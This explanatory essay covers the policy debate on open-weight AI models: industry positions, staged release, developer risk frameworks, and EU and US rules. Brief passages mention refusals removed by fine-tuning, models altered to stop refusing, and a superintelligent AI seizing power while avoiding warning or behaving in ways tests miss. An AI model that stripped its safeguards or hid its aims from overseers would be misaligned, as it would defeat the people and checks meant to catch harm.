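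The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a hospital build on an advanced model without training one or paying a leading company's prices for simple work. Open weights also let customers keep control of their data and change suppliers. On safety, they point out that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. They accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They also ask the government to help researchers and start-ups get computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and tests.

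Commercial interests explain some of this support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that only they control. But OpenAI and Google also signed, although they sell mostly closed models. Signing didn't commit anyone to publish anything, and OpenAI's support had limits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reacted to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

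Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using open models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He instead wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. The tests would cover hacking, biology and the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

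Chip controls and action against distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing has more to do with openness, but Amodei did not explain what should happen to an open model that does badly on the tests. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that Amodei praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers couldn't publish the weights of models that did badly, mandatory testing could eventually prevent the release of all the best open models.

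Mozilla's Krikorian argues that closed models give society less control than Amodei suggests. A company's power to revoke access comes from its contracts, so it applies only to its customers, and Krikorian says the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". Some were, since Anthropic has closed the accounts of people who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. Krikorian's stronger point is that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, and the developers of the most capable ones are mostly beyond the US government's reach. An American law could not recall those models, but it could influence whether an American company publishes its next model.

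Alexander reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and he is neutral too. He expects criminals with open models to do serious but limited damage before anyone can use one to cause a catastrophe, and governments to impose restrictions soon afterwards. He thinks campaigning for a ban before then would use up political goodwill and probably fail. The risk of a superintelligent AI seizing power does, in his view, require action in advance, because such a system would try not to give any warning. But he expects closed models to reach that level about six months before open ones, which would leave some time to prepare.

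Alexander acknowledges that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so a devastating attack might come without a smaller one first. His argument also has a weakness he doesn't discuss, which is that a government that bans open models after an attack can't delete everyone's downloaded copies of the model the attacker used.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) oppose waiting for clear evidence of harm, because developers might discover only after releasing a model that it had crossed a dangerous threshold. They want developers to publish weights only when credible evidence shows that they can control the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, suggests in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that some future weights might be available only to verified users. This approach would not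 affect the great majority of open models. But it requires tests that can show a powerful model is safe, and in biology, researchers still don't know how accurately written tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

### Between closed and open

Developers can also choose an option between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights, such as releasing smaller versions first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Two larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

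This approach, called staged release, gave outside researchers nine months to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. But in August, before OpenAI had released the full model, two computer science graduates published their own model of about the same size. A developer can therefore delay access to an ability only until somebody else publishes a similar model. GPT-2 was also very weak by today's standards, so its smooth release is weak evidence about the risks of releasing a model that can break into computers.

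Developers now have several other options, which they can combine or use in sequence.

| Option | What the developer keeps | What it gives up, or others go without |
|---|---|---|
| Public access through a monitored service | The weights, records of use and the power to close accounts | Users can't inspect the model or run it privately |
| Access for vetted users only | The same, plus a list of who the users are | Most people go without, including many defenders |
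| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The weights, monitoring and the power to revoke access | Users can adapt the model to harmful purposes more easily |
| Download for approved users | A list of who has copies | Direct monitoring; one leaked copy makes the model available to everyone |
| Delayed release | Time to test the model and help defenders prepare | All control over copies once the delay ends |
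| Publishing methods and tests without weights | The weights | Outsiders can't check the results on the model itself |

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how a developer might move through such stages. Thinking Machines is an American company that publishes open-weight models and sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. The paper suggests first giving defenders early access to the model so they can find and repair flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build better protection, while vetted safety researchers studied its internal workings. The public would get monitored access next. The developer would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported it.

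Access to a model's weights helps researchers study some weaknesses that are hard to examine from outside. Thinking Machines points out that researchers used open weights to learn how shallow models' refusals are, finding, for example, that some models' safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer. Vetted access would allow similar work on closed models, but only by people the company had approved.

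Publishing methods without weights works best when other people have a model to try them on. OpenAI described how it had made gpt-oss more dangerous but did not publish the altered weights. Other researchers can repeat the experiment because the original weights are public. Otherwise, they would have to trust OpenAI's account.

Z.ai recently released GLM-5.3 in stages. Its security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights last. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, believes this was the first time a Chinese developer publicly delayed publishing weights for safety reasons. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The company said it had added safeguards against malicious requests, but the model refused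 nothing in Irregular's tests.

The delay was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models that are best at attacking software. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, recorded 410,074 downloads in one month. Z.ai writes there that the model's hacking ability grew faster during training than the company had expected. A developer planning an open release may therefore learn quite late that it needs a more cautious one.

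Thinking Machines decided to publish the weights of its Inkling models without such a delay. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling would add little to the risk from existing open models, some of which were at least as capable in dangerous fields. The company recognises that this reasoning won't be enough as its models approach the frontier. It hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, which is the most important detail of any staged release.

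### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues set out a way for developers to make this decision. Their framework covers only general-purpose models at or near the frontier, and it considers four things together:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including any rules and oversight. The developer of a closed model has some control over this, but the developer of an open one can't know where people will run it.
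- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own.
- The enabling capability is the ability that makes a particular harm possible. For an open model, developers should measure what the most capable attacker could get out of it after further training.
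- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and recommend an overall judgement.

If a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus but has been trained to refuse, its refusals and the company's monitoring give some protection while the model stays closed. Once the developer publishes the weights, a professional team could remove the refusals and share the altered version with people who could never have made it themselves. The framework therefore treats an open model as crossing the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The threshold can also change with protections outside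 the model. If every company that makes DNA to order screened its customers' requests, a society might safely tolerate a model that would be too dangerous without screening.

The result puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights if the risk from altered versions is also acceptable. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures for others to take, such as hosting sites and defenders.

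The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models ahead of these get the most intensive testing, those at the same level get standard tests, and those well behind get lighter checks. This spares small developers a lot of work, but it has the same problem as marginal risk. As closed models improve, an open model can become much more dangerous in absolute terms and still count as well behind. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to periodically review whether the accumulated risk calls for a different threshold.

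They leave out wider systemic risks and the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse. That is reasonable on the evidence, but their own premises could also support a different conclusion, since a developer could switch off a closed model everywhere if it began acting against its users, but not an open one. They also do not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model and causes harm. Their red lines, adopted from an earlier framework, concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation, and so offer little protection to a person whose face appears in sexual deepfakes or whose records a model has memorised.

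No outside body has to agree with the developer's judgement. Z.ai helped write the framework, which presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The framework is more demanding than most developers of open models have reported being in practice, but outsiders can't tell from it whether two weeks was long enough.

### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use isn't enough. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

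The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also classify models below that figure as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against intruders, whether or not the weights are public. Tse and colleagues note that anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks by modifying it takes on the developer's duties.

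The Act thus uses openness to decide which developers do the routine paperwork, and estimated capability to decide which have more serious duties. However, the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training raised its score on ExploitBench from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent in Z.ai's tests. The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. It is less clear whether the Commission can enforce it against Chinese developers, since DeepSeek and Alibaba don't appear to have published even the required training summaries.

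The United States has no comparable law. In July 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, concluded in a report that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government watch for risks and be ready to act. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models.

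Trump signed a new order in June 2026 that invites companies to give the government access to powerful models before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days' access, while the final order asks for up to 30. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a licensing system. White House adviser David Sacks said the order was meant for models with a major advance in hacking ability, so at first the programme seemed to be about capability.

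In August, officials told companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government would therefore test closed models, which their developers can still correct or withdraw, but not open ones, which nobody can recall. The government can still learn about open models after their release, when anyone can test them, as its own centre has done. But by then it is too late to ask the developer to wait. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still hadn't published the programme's rules, so it was unclear which models they covered.

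American export controls also work better on closed models. Anthropic could comply with the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by switching the models off. Nobody can switch off published weights, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only if governments apply them at the right points. Chips are one candidate, because developers need them before they have any weights to publish.

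### Rules based on national origin

In November the Republican chairs of two congressional committees proposed measures based on where a model comes from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already widely used Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's models in customer support. The chairs recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The proposal would extend an existing ban on DeepSeek in civilian federal systems. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the chairs also want a national programme to support American open-weight models.

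The chairs compare these models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions to remove. The comparison fits a company like Anysphere, which built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and would have to repeat much of that work to change the base model. But a company that downloads a model no longer depends on the Chinese developer to keep it running, and the model can't send data to China unless the software around it lets it.

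The chairs warn that Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. This is harder to dismiss, because nobody can find a hidden fault by reading the weights. It is a good reason for caution in government systems, but not for treating every model from one country as equally dangerous. The ban would cover a small Chinese model that sorts photographs as well as GLM-5.3.

The Trump administration has considered going further, with options such as sanctions on Chinese developers and legal liability for American companies that host their models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. An analyst quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* says a complete ban could conflict with constitutional protections for speech, because the models are freely available online. Purchasing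 rules avoid most of this problem, since the government is free to decide what it buys.

Outlook India reports that Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to China's leading models, based on a model's capability and its users' location. The limits would come too late for models that people abroad have already downloaded, but they might stop developers from publishing new ones. If so, they could reduce the supply of Chinese open models more than any American ban would.

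Suppose three companies trained equally dangerous models, each above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These rules and proposals would treat them very differently:

| Rule or proposal | American open model | Chinese open model | American closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full safety duties | Full safety duties | Full safety duties |
| US testing programme | Apparently exempt | Exempt | Developer may volunteer it |
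| House chairs' proposal | No ban | Banned from federal systems and contract work | No ban |

Only the EU would impose the same safety duties on all three. The House chairs' proposal could reduce the government's dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading either of the open models. Amodei's proposed tests and the framework by Tse and colleagues come closer to addressing that danger because both are based on what a model can do. Amodei wants the tests to be compulsory and accepts that they would work only if China took part, while Tse and colleagues leave the decision to the developer. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.
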